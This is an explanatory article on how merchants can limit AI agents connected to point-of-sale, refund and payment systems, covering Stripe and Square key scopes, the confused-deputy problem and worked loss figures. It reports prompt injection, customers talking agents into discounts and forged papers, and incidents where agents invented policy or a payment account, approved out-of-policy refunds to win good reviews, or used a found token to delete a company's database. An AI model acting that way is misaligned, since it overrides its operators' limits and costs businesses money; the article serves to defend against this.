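# Limiting what AI agents can do with point-of-sale, refund and payment systems

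## What does an agent gain when it is connected to a till or a payment account?

A point-of-sale (POS) system is the software and hardware a shop uses to record orders, take payment and issue refunds. A payment processor, a company such as Stripe, moves money between the customer's card and the merchant. Merchants can now connect both to an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools, often over many steps. The agent can answer a complaint and refund the purchase within a minute, but a mistaken refund can go through just as quickly. Merchants limit the damage mainly by narrowing the agent's access, running automatic checks on each transaction, requiring a person to confirm some actions, and keeping a protected record of what happened.

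A hypothetical shop makes 400 card sales a day averaging $30 ($12,000 in total) and gives 12 refunds a day averaging $40 ($480 in total). Its agent reads customer email, looks up orders, issues refunds and edits prices.

### One refund, from the e-mail to the bank

Suppose a customer e-mails a shop to say that a $40 lamp on order 1182 arrived broken. A language model on its own only produces text, so the software around it does everything else. That software gives the model the e-mail, the shop's instructions and a list of tools, each with a name and the values it needs. The model then produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given values. In this case, the function looks up order 1182. The software runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces a second tool call, for a $40 refund.

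In Stripe's *Adding payments to your LLM agentic workflows*, the engineer Steve Kaliski describes tools as code that the model provider can "ask" the agent software to execute. Only ordinary software sits between the request and its execution, so a merchant can put a check there.

The refund reaches the processor through an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that one program accepts from others. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* describes a short request that identifies the payment and, for a partial refund, gives an amount in cents, so $40 becomes 4000. If the amount is missing, Stripe refunds the whole payment. If the lamp had been one item in a $120 order, leaving out the amount would have cost the shop an extra $80.

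The request includes an access key, a secret string that identifies the shop's account and determines which operations Stripe will allow. Stripe can check that the key is valid, that the payment exists and that the refund does not exceed it, but it does not receive the e-mail and cannot find out whether the lamp was broken.

Developers used to build a separate connection for every service they wanted a model to reach. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) replaces much of that work. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents it as an open standard in which a service runs an MCP server and an AI application connects to it as a client. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported in July 2026 that monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits had passed 400 million, a fourfold rise that year. Downloads are a poor measure of how many tills are connected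 to agents, but a shop no longer needs much engineering to connect one.

Stripe runs such a server. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes one general tool for reading data and another for writing it, which together cover customers, refunds, invoices, subscriptions, coupons, prices and more. A shop can connect its agent with a key that the shop creates for it, or through OAuth, where a staff member signs in and lets an application act on behalf of their own account. An agent that can only look up orders could still do harm by leaking a customer's details, but write access also lets it give away the shop's money.

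### Where the money goes, and how it comes back

In a card sale, the customer's bank first puts a hold on the amount (authorisation), and the shop then takes the money (capture). Hotels often authorise a payment before the guest arrives and capture it days later, at checkout. According to Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method*, a hold usually lasts 7 days for an online card payment and 2 days for one in person, though Visa allows almost 5 days in person. If the shop has not captured the payment by then, the hold expires and the customer keeps the money.

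A void cancels a payment before it completes, and with Stripe it costs the shop nothing. Once the payment has succeeded, the shop has to issue a refund instead, and the money comes out of its balance with the processor. Stripe keeps the processing fee from the original sale and may also charge for the refund.

Stripe sends refunds only to the original payment method, and the refunds on a charge cannot add up to more than the charge. So an agent with only this refund tool cannot send money to a stranger's card, but it can still refund $40 for a lamp the customer has kept. The limit also applies to each charge separately, so in a shop that adds 400 charges a day, the total the agent could refund grows with every sale.

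Other systems allow refunds to a card other than the one that paid. Toast, which sells POS systems to restaurants, offers this as an optional "unlinked" refund. Toast's *Permissions Reference Guide* gives the example of a customer who has lost the original card. The feature helps such customers, but it removes the protection that ties a refund to its buyer.

Mistaken refunds are hard to take back. Stripe allows some card refunds to be canceled for a short period, but not those processed as reversals, which remove the original charge from the customer's statement. Card refunds can be canceled only through the Dashboard, the website where staff manage the account. If an agent issues a wrong card refund through the API, it cannot use the API to cancel it, so a person has to notice the mistake in time and log in to the Dashboard.

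A payout moves the shop's balance from the processor to the shop's own bank account. It takes one API request, according to Stripe's *Create a payout*, provided the balance covers it. Because the money stays with the shop, a payout is mostly harmless as long as nobody has changed the bank details. If somebody has, the shop has few remedies. It can cancel a manual payout that is still pending, but Stripe allows reversals only for connected accounts (those of businesses that take payments through another company's platform) with US or Canadian banks, according to *Reverse a payout*.

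A chargeback, also called a dispute, starts when a cardholder questions a payment. The card issuer reverses the payment immediately, and the processor debits the shop for the amount plus a fee, as Stripe's *Disputes and fraud* describes. Contesting the dispute usually costs a further fee, but Stripe's *Disputes* says that this fee and the disputed amount are returned if the shop wins. An agent does not issue chargebacks, but it can provoke them by refusing refunds that customers deserve, which is a risk of limits that are too tight. It can also give back too much. With bank debits, if the agent issues a refund while the customer's bank is opening a dispute, the customer may receive the money twice.

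### Value that moves without looking like a payment

Unlike a refund, a price edit can lose the shop money without showing up as money leaving. Suppose the agent misreads an instruction and cuts every price by 10 percent. If the number of sales holds steady, the shop loses $1,200 a day, two and a half times what it pays out in refunds, and every transaction in the till looks like a normal sale. To recover the difference, the shop would have to ask each buyer to pay more for something they already own.

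Discounts and promotion codes have the same effect on every purchase they apply to. Gift card value and loyalty points are claims on future goods. Adding $100 to a gift card takes nothing out of the bank that day, and the merchant loses money only when the holder spends it.

Stripe's list of operations for agents uses the words "Human confirmation" to mark those that visibly move money, including creating a refund and sending money to an outside recipient. Creating a coupon, a promotion code or a price has no such mark. A coupon costs nothing until somebody redeems it, and the shop can delete it first, which is a reason to treat coupons differently. But a shop that makes 400 sales in a ten-hour day makes one every 90 seconds, so a customer will soon buy a popular item at the wrong price. Stripe also advises merchants to switch on the tool-approval setting in their AI application, which lets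 a person review calls before they run and could catch the price change too.

| Action | Who ends up with the value | How the shop gets it back |
|---|---|---|
| Void before capture | The customer | Takes a new payment |
| Refund to the original card | The customer who paid | Cancels it in the Dashboard, if the refund still allows that |
| Refund to a different card | Whoever holds that card | Has to pursue a person who may never have bought anything |
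| Payout | The shop, if the bank details are right | Cancels it while pending, if manual |
| Discount or promotion code | Each buyer who uses it | Withdraws the offer; completed sales stand |
| Price cut | Every buyer until someone notices | Restores the price; completed sales stand |
| Gift card value or loyalty points | The holder | Corrects the balance, if the holder has not spent it |

### How shops already limit their staff

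Shop owners have always had to let people they do not entirely trust use the till, and point-of-sale software reflects this. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers, two of which apply directly to a shop.

Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, so it is useful even if nobody is malicious. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority, which requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. The paper's example is an airline whose booking clerks can make and cancel reservations but cannot print the passenger list. In the hypothetical shop, the agent that answers complaints can also edit prices, which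 least privilege would allow only if its job required it. Under complete mediation, the system would check the twelfth refund of the day in the same way as the first. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one should be reviewed carefully.

Shopify, which sells software for online and physical shops, gives each member of till staff a role, which is a named set of permissions. According to *Give staff permissions with POS roles*, the owner can set refunds, custom discounts, tax edits and several other actions to "Allowed", "Denied" or "Approval required". If refunds require approval, a cashier can begin one, but an approver must enter a PIN to complete it. The approver needs both the right to approve and permission for that particular action, so a supervisor who cannot give refunds cannot approve a colleague's. *Set up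 manager approvals for more control over new POS permissions* (2020) introduced the approval setting for five kinds of action. Shopify later moved roles and PINs into the general user settings, and existing staff kept their access (*Unified staff permissions for retail teams*, 2026).

Toast divides permissions more finely. Its guide lists 33 manager permissions, including separate ones for applying discounts, adding value to a gift card, adjusting reward points, refunding payments and making unlinked refunds. A narrower refund permission covers only payments from the same business day. Changing a price at the till and managing the bank account that receives the restaurant's deposits each require a separate permission. Employees can grant only the permissions they hold themselves.

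Toast's *Access permissions reference* explains many of these permissions by what an employee can do "without asking for a manager's help", which also fairly describes what an agent gains when a shop connects it. But the manager's PIN prompt appears on the till, so an agent that sends refunds straight to the processor with an API key never reaches it. The roles the shop has set up don't restrict these refunds unless someone builds equivalent controls into the agent's connection to the processor.

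### Where the comparison with a cashier fails

Giving the agent the cashier's permissions would be a reasonable start but not enough, because those permissions depend on facts about cashiers that nobody had to write down.

One thing an agent gains is speed. A cashier serves one customer at a time, with colleagues nearby and a queue forming. A manager can check each of twelve refunds in a day, and would be unlikely to miss two hundred before lunch. Toast's refund permissions restrict which payments an employee can refund, but not how many. This hardly matters with a person at the till, because the work itself limits the number. An agent can issue refunds as fast as the software around it and the payment processor will accept them.

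Connecting an agent also makes it harder to hold someone accountable for a refund. Saltzer and Schroeder defined a "principal" as the entity to which a system grants authority, and called it the unit of accountability. A cashier's PIN identifies a person who can explain the refund and has a job to lose, whereas an agent's key identifies only a piece of software. The fault might lie with the model, with whoever wrote its instructions, or with the customer who wrote the e-mail. If the agent uses OAuth to act on behalf of a staff member's account, the refund may be traced to somebody who never saw the complaint. The shop can stop the agent by revoking its key, but doing so does not deter anyone.

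Customers can also influence what the agent does. A cashier knows that a customer is not the boss, but a language model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's e-mail as text in the same input, and it can act on the wrong one. Stripe warns merchants about prompt injection, in which text planted in material that the model reads causes it to follow someone else's instructions. Agents can be unpredictable even when customers are honest. Stripe's Kaliski describes their behaviour as non-deterministic, meaning that the same e-mail can lead to different actions on different occasions, and recommends trying the agent in test mode before it handles real money.

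Cashiers fall for false stories too, and a well-built agent might be harder to fool than a tired, inexperienced cashier, though a shop would have to measure this. But a cashier who hears the same unlikely story from three customers in a row may grow suspicious and call the manager. An agent that handles each e-mail as a separate task, with no record of the others in its input, cannot notice the repetition.

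## How can one error or planted instruction spread into many losses?

A wrong $40 refund costs the hypothetical shop about two minutes of sales. The loss grows when the agent repeats the mistake on the next e-mail, or when other software relies on the incorrect record. A misreading, a repeated request, a persuasive customer and a planted instruction can all produce the same $40 refund, but a fix for one often doesn't prevent the others.

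### Misreadings and repeats

The most ordinary cause is that the agent gets the shop's policy or the customer's order wrong. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died, and it replied that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada had no such policy. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). The chatbot could only produce text, so the airline could still refuse the claim, and it did. An agent with a refund tool could have paid the claim immediately.

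Agents also make arithmetic errors. In Kommersant's *ИИ-агенты провалили задания* ("AI agents failed their tasks"), the Russian executive Alexei Egorov describes pricing agents that combined two 20 percent discounts and got 80 percent.

Researchers can measure how often agents break a shop's rules when nobody is attacking them. *τ-bench*, which Yao and colleagues published in 2024, gives an agent access to a fictional shop's order database and a written policy, while a second language model plays the customer. The agent fails a task if the database ends up in the wrong state or if its replies leave out information the customer needed. A failure can therefore be a refund that the policy forbids or a return that the agent wrongly refused. GPT-4o, then a leading model, had less than a one-in-four chance of getting a retail task right eight times in a row. Newer models do far better, but the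 drop in success over repeated attempts still matters to a shop. If an agent handled 95 percent of refunds correctly and its errors were independent, it would get through a day of 12 refunds without a mistake only 54 percent of the time.

An agent's errors can share a cause. IBM reportedly found a customer-service agent that had begun approving refunds outside company policy after such approvals brought in good reviews. *Riscurile tăcute ale inteligenței artificiale*, by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, relays this account from CNBC but doesn't name the business or give the sum. If the account is accurate, the agent's errors consistently favored customers, and anyone who asked for a refund could have benefited.

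An agent can also issue the same refund twice without misreading anything. Suppose the lamp was part of a $120 order and the agent asks the processor to refund $40. The processor pays, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent's software reports an error, and the model tries again. Stripe's rule that refunds cannot exceed the original charge doesn't prevent this, because even three $40 refunds fit within $120. The shop pays twice unless its software gives both requests the same idempotency key, a unique label that lets the payment system recognise a repeat. If the lamp had been the whole order, the second refund would have failed, so a shop could run for months before discovering the fault.

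### Persuasion and planted text

A British shop owner wrote on Reddit that a customer had talked his chatbot into a 25 percent discount, then negotiated it up to 80 percent and placed an order of more than £8,000. When the owner tried to cancel, the customer threatened to take him to court. Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* reports the story based only on the owner's post.

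Others lie about the facts. The Paypers reports that two-thirds of merchants in a Ravelin survey have already seen fake refund evidence made with AI. Ravelin sells fraud prevention, so it has an interest in the problem looking large. Still, the jeweller Pandora told the same outlet that refund abuse has worried it more than card fraud since the pandemic. Its fraud manager, Pablo Stobbia, described someone returning the wrong product in place of an expensive diamond or gold item and supporting the claim with a manipulated photo. Pandora therefore checks order history and past chargebacks as well as the photo. The hypothetical shop's agent can look up orders, but unless its tools also show earlier claims, it has little evidence beyond the e-mail.

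Someone who plants an instruction through prompt injection need not have bought anything. The instruction may be in an e-mail, a buyer's checkout note or a supplier's invoice that the agent reads while doing another job. A shop can't solve this by having the model ignore every instruction it reads, because agents depend on some of them. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that a tool's documentation is also outside text, and that it has to change what an agent does. They distinguish harmful injection from useful adjustment by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. A supplier's invoice can properly state when payment is due, but it shouldn't cause the agent to refund a customer's order. The model receives both kinds of instruction as text in the same input, however, and their origin is hard to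 establish.

Even a very reliable model is not a barrier in the security engineering sense, because it sometimes fails. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast it with a processor's memory protection, which blocks a forbidden operation every time. If a model correctly refuses 99 percent of unauthorised requests, an attacker can look for the 1 percent it accepts. If attempts were independent, 100 e-mails would give a 63 percent chance that at least one gets through, and repetition would raise the attacker's chances at any failure rate above zero. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker can learn from failures, which makes the odds worse for the shop, but a model may refuse the same text every time, which makes them better.

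### The confused deputy

Computer scientists described the underlying problem decades before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a system directory, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

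The same directory held the company's billing records. One user learned the billing file's name and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the request and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy found that the obvious repairs didn't work. The compiler couldn't refuse every file in the system directory, because some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. A list of forbidden names would need an update each time somebody added a sensitive file. The code was correct when written and became wrong only when the staff gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler was a "confused deputy" because it held authority from two sources, its user and its operator, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given request.

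An agent with a refund key is in the same position. The customer who writes about the lamp cannot issue refunds, but the agent can, using the shop's key. The request that reaches Stripe looks the same whether the manager's policy or the customer's text led to it. An agent that answers e-mail safely on Monday may also become dangerous on Tuesday because the owner has let it edit prices, even though its instructions have not changed.

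Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and grants the right to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would have to give the compiler a capability for the file, and he could give only one he had. In the shop, the software that handles the lamp complaint would give the agent a permission that works only for order 1182. The agent then couldn't refund any other order, even if it followed planted instructions to do so.

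That would contain the damage, but it wouldn't show whether the lamp was broken. The comparison with Tymshare's compiler is also inexact, because the compiler did what its code specified with a bad file name, while a language model can take on an entirely new task from the text it reads. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from a security company, still recommends capabilities for agents, arguing that agents will multiply confused deputies "at superhuman rates".

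### From one wrong refund to five wrong records

Suppose Anna bought a lamp on order 1128 and it arrived broken. Beth bought the same lamp on order 1182 and is happy with it. Anna e-mails the shop, the agent swaps two digits, and the following happens:

1. The agent refunds $40 on order 1182. The money goes to Beth's card, because Stripe returns money only to the card that paid.
2. The shop has set its POS system to put refunded goods back into stock. The lamp was sold out, and the count now rises from zero to one, although no lamp has come back. The website offers it for sale and a third customer buys it. The shop has to refund that order too, and Stripe keeps the processing fee.
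3. The loyalty program takes back the points that Beth earned on her lamp. If she has already spent them, her balance goes negative.
4. The accounting software records a return, lowers the day's revenue by $40 and reduces the sales tax that the shop expects to owe.
5. The agent writes to Anna that her money is on its way. It isn't. After a week she either writes again or disputes the payment with her bank, which adds a fee.

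Every program after the agent worked correctly, but each processed the refund record as if it were true, so their records now agree. A bookkeeper who compares the accounts with the processor's report will find a $40 refund in both and move on. To catch the error, somebody has to notice that Beth never complained or that the shelf is empty.

The shop has to make several separate corrections. If it cancels the refund in the Dashboard in time, it gets the $40 back, but Beth's points and the stock count stay wrong unless somebody has built software to reverse them too. The shop cannot unsend the message to Anna, and Air Canada's case suggests that a business may have to honour what its software told a customer (discussed later under liability).

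The first mistake can also come from outside the agent. Who Gives A Crap, a toilet paper company, e-mailed a customer about a new subscription price. The price was rising from $66 to $69.50 for 48 rolls, but the e-mail mistakenly said 24 rolls, which more than doubled the stated price per roll. Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, reports that the company's AI agent confirmed the wrong figure when the customer asked about it. The company then suspended the agent. The agent's confirmation made the typo more credible, whereas a person with the price list at hand might have caught it.

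### One wrong price and every order after it

A single price error can lose money on every later sale of the product, while a refund error has to be repeated to cost more. Suppose the agent enters $4.00 as the price of the $40 lamp. The shop pays its supplier $25 for each lamp, so it loses $21 on every one it sells at that price.

The till and the website read the same record, so both charge $4 from then on, even if the agent does nothing more. Sales will probably rise as people tell each other about the $4 lamp. If the shop has software that reorders popular goods, it registers the sudden demand as a success and buys more lamps to sell at a loss.

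The error can also cause losses on earlier sales. Many shops refund the difference when a price falls soon after a purchase. If this shop does, customers who paid $40 last week can ask for $36 back, and the agent would be following policy when it paid them.

A user quoted by Kommersant described a similar real case on a small scale, though the user's account is the only evidence for it. An AI assistant wrote the discount function for a small shop and took the instructions too literally, so customers could use a promotion code several times. The shop found the fault quickly but still lost about 40,000 roubles. The assistant had finished its work before the first loss, and ordinary code then applied the mistake to order after order, so monitoring the assistant's later behaviour would not have revealed it.

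A faulty reading can also trigger the same action repeatedly. John Bruggeman, a security executive at the technology company CBTS, described a drinks manufacturer whose AI system did not recognise new holiday labels and treated them as a sign of an error. The system kept ordering more production runs, and the company ended up with hundreds of thousands of surplus cans, according to Știrile ProTV.

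### Harmless permissions that combine

An owner might split the work between two agents. The first reads customer e-mail and writes notes on orders, but cannot move money. The second reads those notes and the payment records and issues refunds, but never sees e-mail from outside. Someone who reviewed each agent's permissions separately would probably approve both.

Together, though, the two agents give a stranger a way to reach the shop's money. The first agent copies text from the stranger's e-mail into an order note, and the refund agent treats the note as if it had been written inside the business. Splitting the work between two agents may even make matters worse if the owner has told the refund agent that order notes are trustworthy.

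*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to look for such combinations in advance by drawing a graph of all the agents in an organisation. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second can read. Arrows run both ways between agents that can exchange messages, because even an agent that only carries out another's requests sends back results, which can contain planted text.

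A graph with every possible arrow would be useless in a large company, so Parisel keeps only the arrows that span a large enough distance. The distance comes from a tree of the organisation's resources. For two different resources it is

F × 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both, and F is a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with their sensitivity. If the shop's tree has a customer-service branch and a finance branch, the order notes and the payment records have only the root in common. There D is 0, and the distance lies between 0.5 and 1. Two resources within customer service have a D of 1 and a distance between 0.125 and 0.25. Because each level of depth changes the distance by a factor of four and F can at most double it, sensitivity never outweighs the structure of the tree.

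The strength of an arrow is the largest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. A threshold of 0.5 includes the arrow from the e-mail agent to the refund agent but excludes arrows between agents that work only within customer service. The owner chooses the threshold, and the theory has no rule for setting it.

The method is a screening tool, in which an arrow means only that one agent could influence another. Parisel explicitly does not claim that anybody could use that influence to command the second agent. The paper illustrates the method on an example organisation and does not test whether the arrows predict real incidents. A shop with two agents hardly needs the formula, because it can ask directly what an outsider could write that the refund agent will later read.

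### Shops that agents have run

The fullest record of an agent handling prices and discounts comes from Project Vend, in which Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, in 2025, the agent (Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius) chose the stock, set prices at the checkout and dealt with customers over Slack, and the shop lost money.

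Several of the causes described above occurred in a single shop that the agent ran from a fridge. For a time, the agent told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without looking up what they cost and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Employees talked it into handing out discount codes, and other customers then used those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. When an employee pointed out that almost all the customers qualified for the 25 percent staff discount, the agent said it would stop offering codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic attributed much of this to the model's training as a helpful assistant and to a lack of proper business tools.

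Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The company gave the agent a customer database and let it always see what each item had cost. It also added a second agent as chief executive, with authority over financial decisions. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

It is doubtful whether the chief executive agent helped. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, but the new agent tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up an item's whole price rather than part of it. It refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic attributes this to both agents running on the same underlying model and sharing its blind spots. More routine changes seem to have helped most. Instructions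 made the sales agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and better prompts reduced the unwise discounts.

The shift from discounts to refunds should worry anyone who plans to control an agent one action at a time. Customers still wanted money off and the agents were still inclined to agree, so the agents gave money away through refunds instead.

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal had its newsroom try the same system. Joanna Stern's article, republished by To Vima, describes two versions. The first ran on Sonnet 3.7 and followed its rules while only a few people could write to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One cited a company rule that did not exist, and the agent cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. The article's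 original headline, preserved in the AI Incident Database, gives the loss as "hundreds of dollars". The newsroom returned the PlayStation, which may account for the difference.

The second version used Sonnet 4.5 and the chief executive agent. It refused price cuts until a journalist supplied forged board papers suspending the chief executive's authority. Both agents eventually accepted the papers, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent's context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once, had filled up, so earlier instructions carried less weight. Anthropic's Logan Graham also said that the model had fewer guardrails than the models the company gives its customers.

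A shop owner can't use these trials to estimate how often a current agent would fail, because the models date from 2025 and the customers were colleagues who enjoyed trying to break the system and had no reason to fear being caught. The trials are better evidence that a second agent provides little independent check when it runs on the same model and receives the same forged papers.

### A wrong payment in 2026

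In February 2026, a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde, which controlled its own cryptocurrency wallet, received a public request on X for 4 SOL, worth about $300, to cover a medical expense. It sent the stranger 52.4 million of its own tokens. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values them at $441,000, while DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* gives a paper value of about $250,000. Thinly traded tokens have no firm price, so both figures are only estimates of what the owner could have sold them for.

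The developer, Nik Pash, blamed a session reset that wiped the agent's memory of its own state, DEXTools reports. The stranger had asked only for a small donation, but the agent sent at least 800 times that amount, on either valuation, in a single transfer. The transfer was irreversible, whereas a shop can sometimes cancel a card refund. A shop's agent can lose its memory in the same way, and if it restarts halfway through a batch of refunds with no record of which ones it has made, it may start the whole batch again.

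### What the shop could lose

Suppose that the hypothetical shop's sales stay refundable for 90 days and that its agent holds a refund key without any other limit. The most it could refund is

400 sales × $30 × 90 days = $1,080,000.

The actual limit is slightly lower, because the shop has already routinely refunded about $43,200 of those sales. The balance with the processor might also run out first. But $1.08 million is a quarter of the shop's yearly sales, and the figure doesn't shrink over time, because each new day of sales replaces the one that drops out of the window.

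This is the maximum loss, and the expected loss is much lower. If one refund in 20 is wrong, as in the earlier example, the shop loses an average of $24 a day, or $8,760 a year. If there is also a one in 1,000 chance each year that somebody drains the entire $1.08 million, that adds $1,080 a year to the expected loss, about an eighth of what everyday mistakes cost. Both probabilities are invented, but they show why an owner who looks only at averages may ignore the drain, even though the shop can absorb $24 a day indefinitely and may well not survive losing $1.08 million.

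The total loss falls between the everyday loss and the ceiling, depending on how fast the fault costs money and how long someone takes to stop it.

| Fault | Loss after 10 minutes | After 1 hour | After 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 wrong refunds of $40 over a ten-hour day | $8 | $48 | $480 |
| Every price 10 percent too low | $20 | $120 | $1,200 |
| A wrong $30 refund every ten seconds | $1,800 | $10,800 | $108,000 |
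| A wrong $30 refund every second | $18,000 | $108,000 | $1,080,000 |

At one refund a second, the agent would refund all 36,000 sales in ten hours, roughly the time between closing and opening. An owner who checks the account each morning would find out only after the last refund had gone through. A slow fault leaves more time to step in, but people are less likely to notice it. Prices set 10 percent too low would cost $108,000 over 90 days, the same as ten hours of a wrong refund every ten seconds.

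Some damage happens too fast for anyone to stop it. On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The deletion took a single call and nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent had run into a problem with its credentials during a routine task, searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Aquino (2026) writes in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that the founder was still restoring service thirty hours later.

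No money moved in that case, and losses from refunds would build more slowly. Stripe limits each refund to the value of one sale, so nine seconds at one refund a second would cost the shop $270. An alarm within the first few minutes could still limit the loss. A payout isn't limited to the value of one sale, so if somebody has changed the bank details, a single request can send away the whole available balance.

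## How narrowly can an agent's access be scoped?

The shop's worst case, a loss of $1.08 million, assumed an agent whose refund key had no limit beyond Stripe's own rules. An owner can't prevent the model from ever making mistakes but can decide what its key allows. A key's scope is the set of operations it permits, and a merchant can usually restrict it to far fewer operations than the full account allows. The minimum scope depends on how the payment company divides its permissions. Stripe and Square divide them differently, which affects whether an agent that takes payments can also refund them.

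### Limits inside and outside the model

If an owner tells an agent not to issue refunds, a planted instruction can override that. The refund then goes through if the agent's key still permits refunds.

The owner can also leave the refund tool off the list of tools that the model receives. This makes a refund less likely, but it prevents one only if the agent's software refuses calls to unlisted tools. Models sometimes make such calls. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's small model Llama-3.1-8B 544 simulated tasks, and in 96 of them it called a tool that didn't exist. If a made-up name matched a real function that the software would still run, leaving the tool off the list would not block the call.

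The payment company's servers enforce the limits on an API key, so an e-mail that fools the model can't change them. If the key lacks refund permission, the agent gets an error when it tries to issue a refund. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan similarly argues for keeping credentials away from agents that don't need them, because an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, whatever the model's reasoning.

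The owner can also limit which accounts the agent can reach. When a staff member connects an agent to Stripe through OAuth, they choose one or more live accounts or sandboxes (test environments) and can set different permissions for each. A chain with a separate Stripe account for every branch can therefore confine an agent to one branch. Square's permissions specify a type of record and whether the application may read or write it, but not which branch it may access. A Square seller with several branches in one account would have to enforce that limit in its own software.

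Finally, access can expire. An expiry date doesn't prevent any particular refund, but it limits how long a forgotten or stolen credential remains useful.

The payment company can't tell from these limits whether a particular refund is justified. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that a system should decide at each tool call whether the agent has authority, because an agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for the request it is making. A key that lets the agent refund the broken lamp also lets it refund the shop's other 36,000 recent sales. To tell these refunds apart, the shop needs to check the amount and recipient of each call, which the next section covers.

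### What a Stripe key can permit

Every Stripe account comes with a secret key, and whoever holds it can do anything in the account, including issuing refunds, reading customer data and triggering payouts. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* recommends restricted keys instead, especially for AI agents. The merchant chooses None, Read or Write for each kind of record, and every setting starts at None. Write includes Read, so an agent that can issue refunds can also look through past charges.

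These permissions don't map neatly to jobs in a shop. In Stripe's *API permissions reference*, looking up charges and refunds requires `charge_read`, while `charge_write` covers changing or cancelling an existing refund and capturing a charge that is on hold. The table has no entry for creating a refund. That probably requires `charge_write` too, but a shop should confirm this in a sandbox. Editing prices requires `plan_write`, while coupons and promotion codes each have their own permission. A shop can therefore let an agent edit prices without letting it create discounts, although a price cut can give away just as much money.

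Withholding `charge_write` doesn't fully prevent an agent from giving money back, because some other permissions allow it in less obvious ways. `customer_write` sounds like permission to correct an address, but it also lets the holder add entries to a customer's balance, including credits that reduce a later invoice. `terminal_reader_write` is for managing the card readers on the counter, but it also lets the holder refund a payment through the reader.

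To work out which permissions a key needs, Stripe suggests running the software in a sandbox, reading the log of its requests and removing any permission it didn't use. This suits ordinary code, which makes much the same requests every time. An agent may do the same job differently from one run to the next, so a week of logs can miss a permission that it needs only occasionally. An owner who relies on the log can also grant too much access, because if the agent made a more powerful request than the job required, the log records it as a success and the owner keeps the permission it used.

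How long an agent can access Stripe's MCP server depends on whether it uses OAuth or a key. An OAuth session ends 14 days after a staff member first authorises it, even if the application keeps renewing its token. Software that works independently can get persistent access with an agent key, a restricted key tagged "Agent".

The 14-day limit mainly helps with forgotten connections. An agent that issued a wrong $30 refund every second would drain the shop's funds long before a new session ended, whereas a permission that expired after five minutes would limit the loss to $9,000. The limit also requires somebody to sign in again about 26 times a year, and an agent that answers e-mail overnight stops working when the session ends. Many owners will probably choose an agent key for that reason and give up the automatic expiry.

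A staff member can also revoke an OAuth session early, but only for the account and environment they are viewing. The session stays active in any other account it covers, so an owner who revokes it for one branch may leave another connected.

Stripe has announced that from December 2026 its MCP server will accept only OAuth and agent keys, and will reject full secret keys and restricted keys not tagged as agent keys. As of November 20, 2026, the rule had not taken effect, and Stripe's documentation gave merchants until November 30 to switch. The rule should remove the most dangerous way of connecting an agent to this server. But nothing in the announcement stops an owner from giving an agent key Write access to every kind of record, and the rule doesn't cover software that sends requests to Stripe's API without using the MCP server.

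The permissions on the key matter all the more because the server has only one general tool for writing data. An owner who removes it loses both refunds and price edits, so only the key can allow one without the other. (Stripe's approval rules, which can distinguish the two, come up in the section on human confirmation.)

### Square's payment permission

An application that connects to a seller's account on Square, a point-of-sale and payment processing company, requests permissions by name. The same permission, `PAYMENTS_WRITE`, covers both taking and refunding payments. It also covers cancelling a payment, saving a customer's card and starting a refund on a card terminal.

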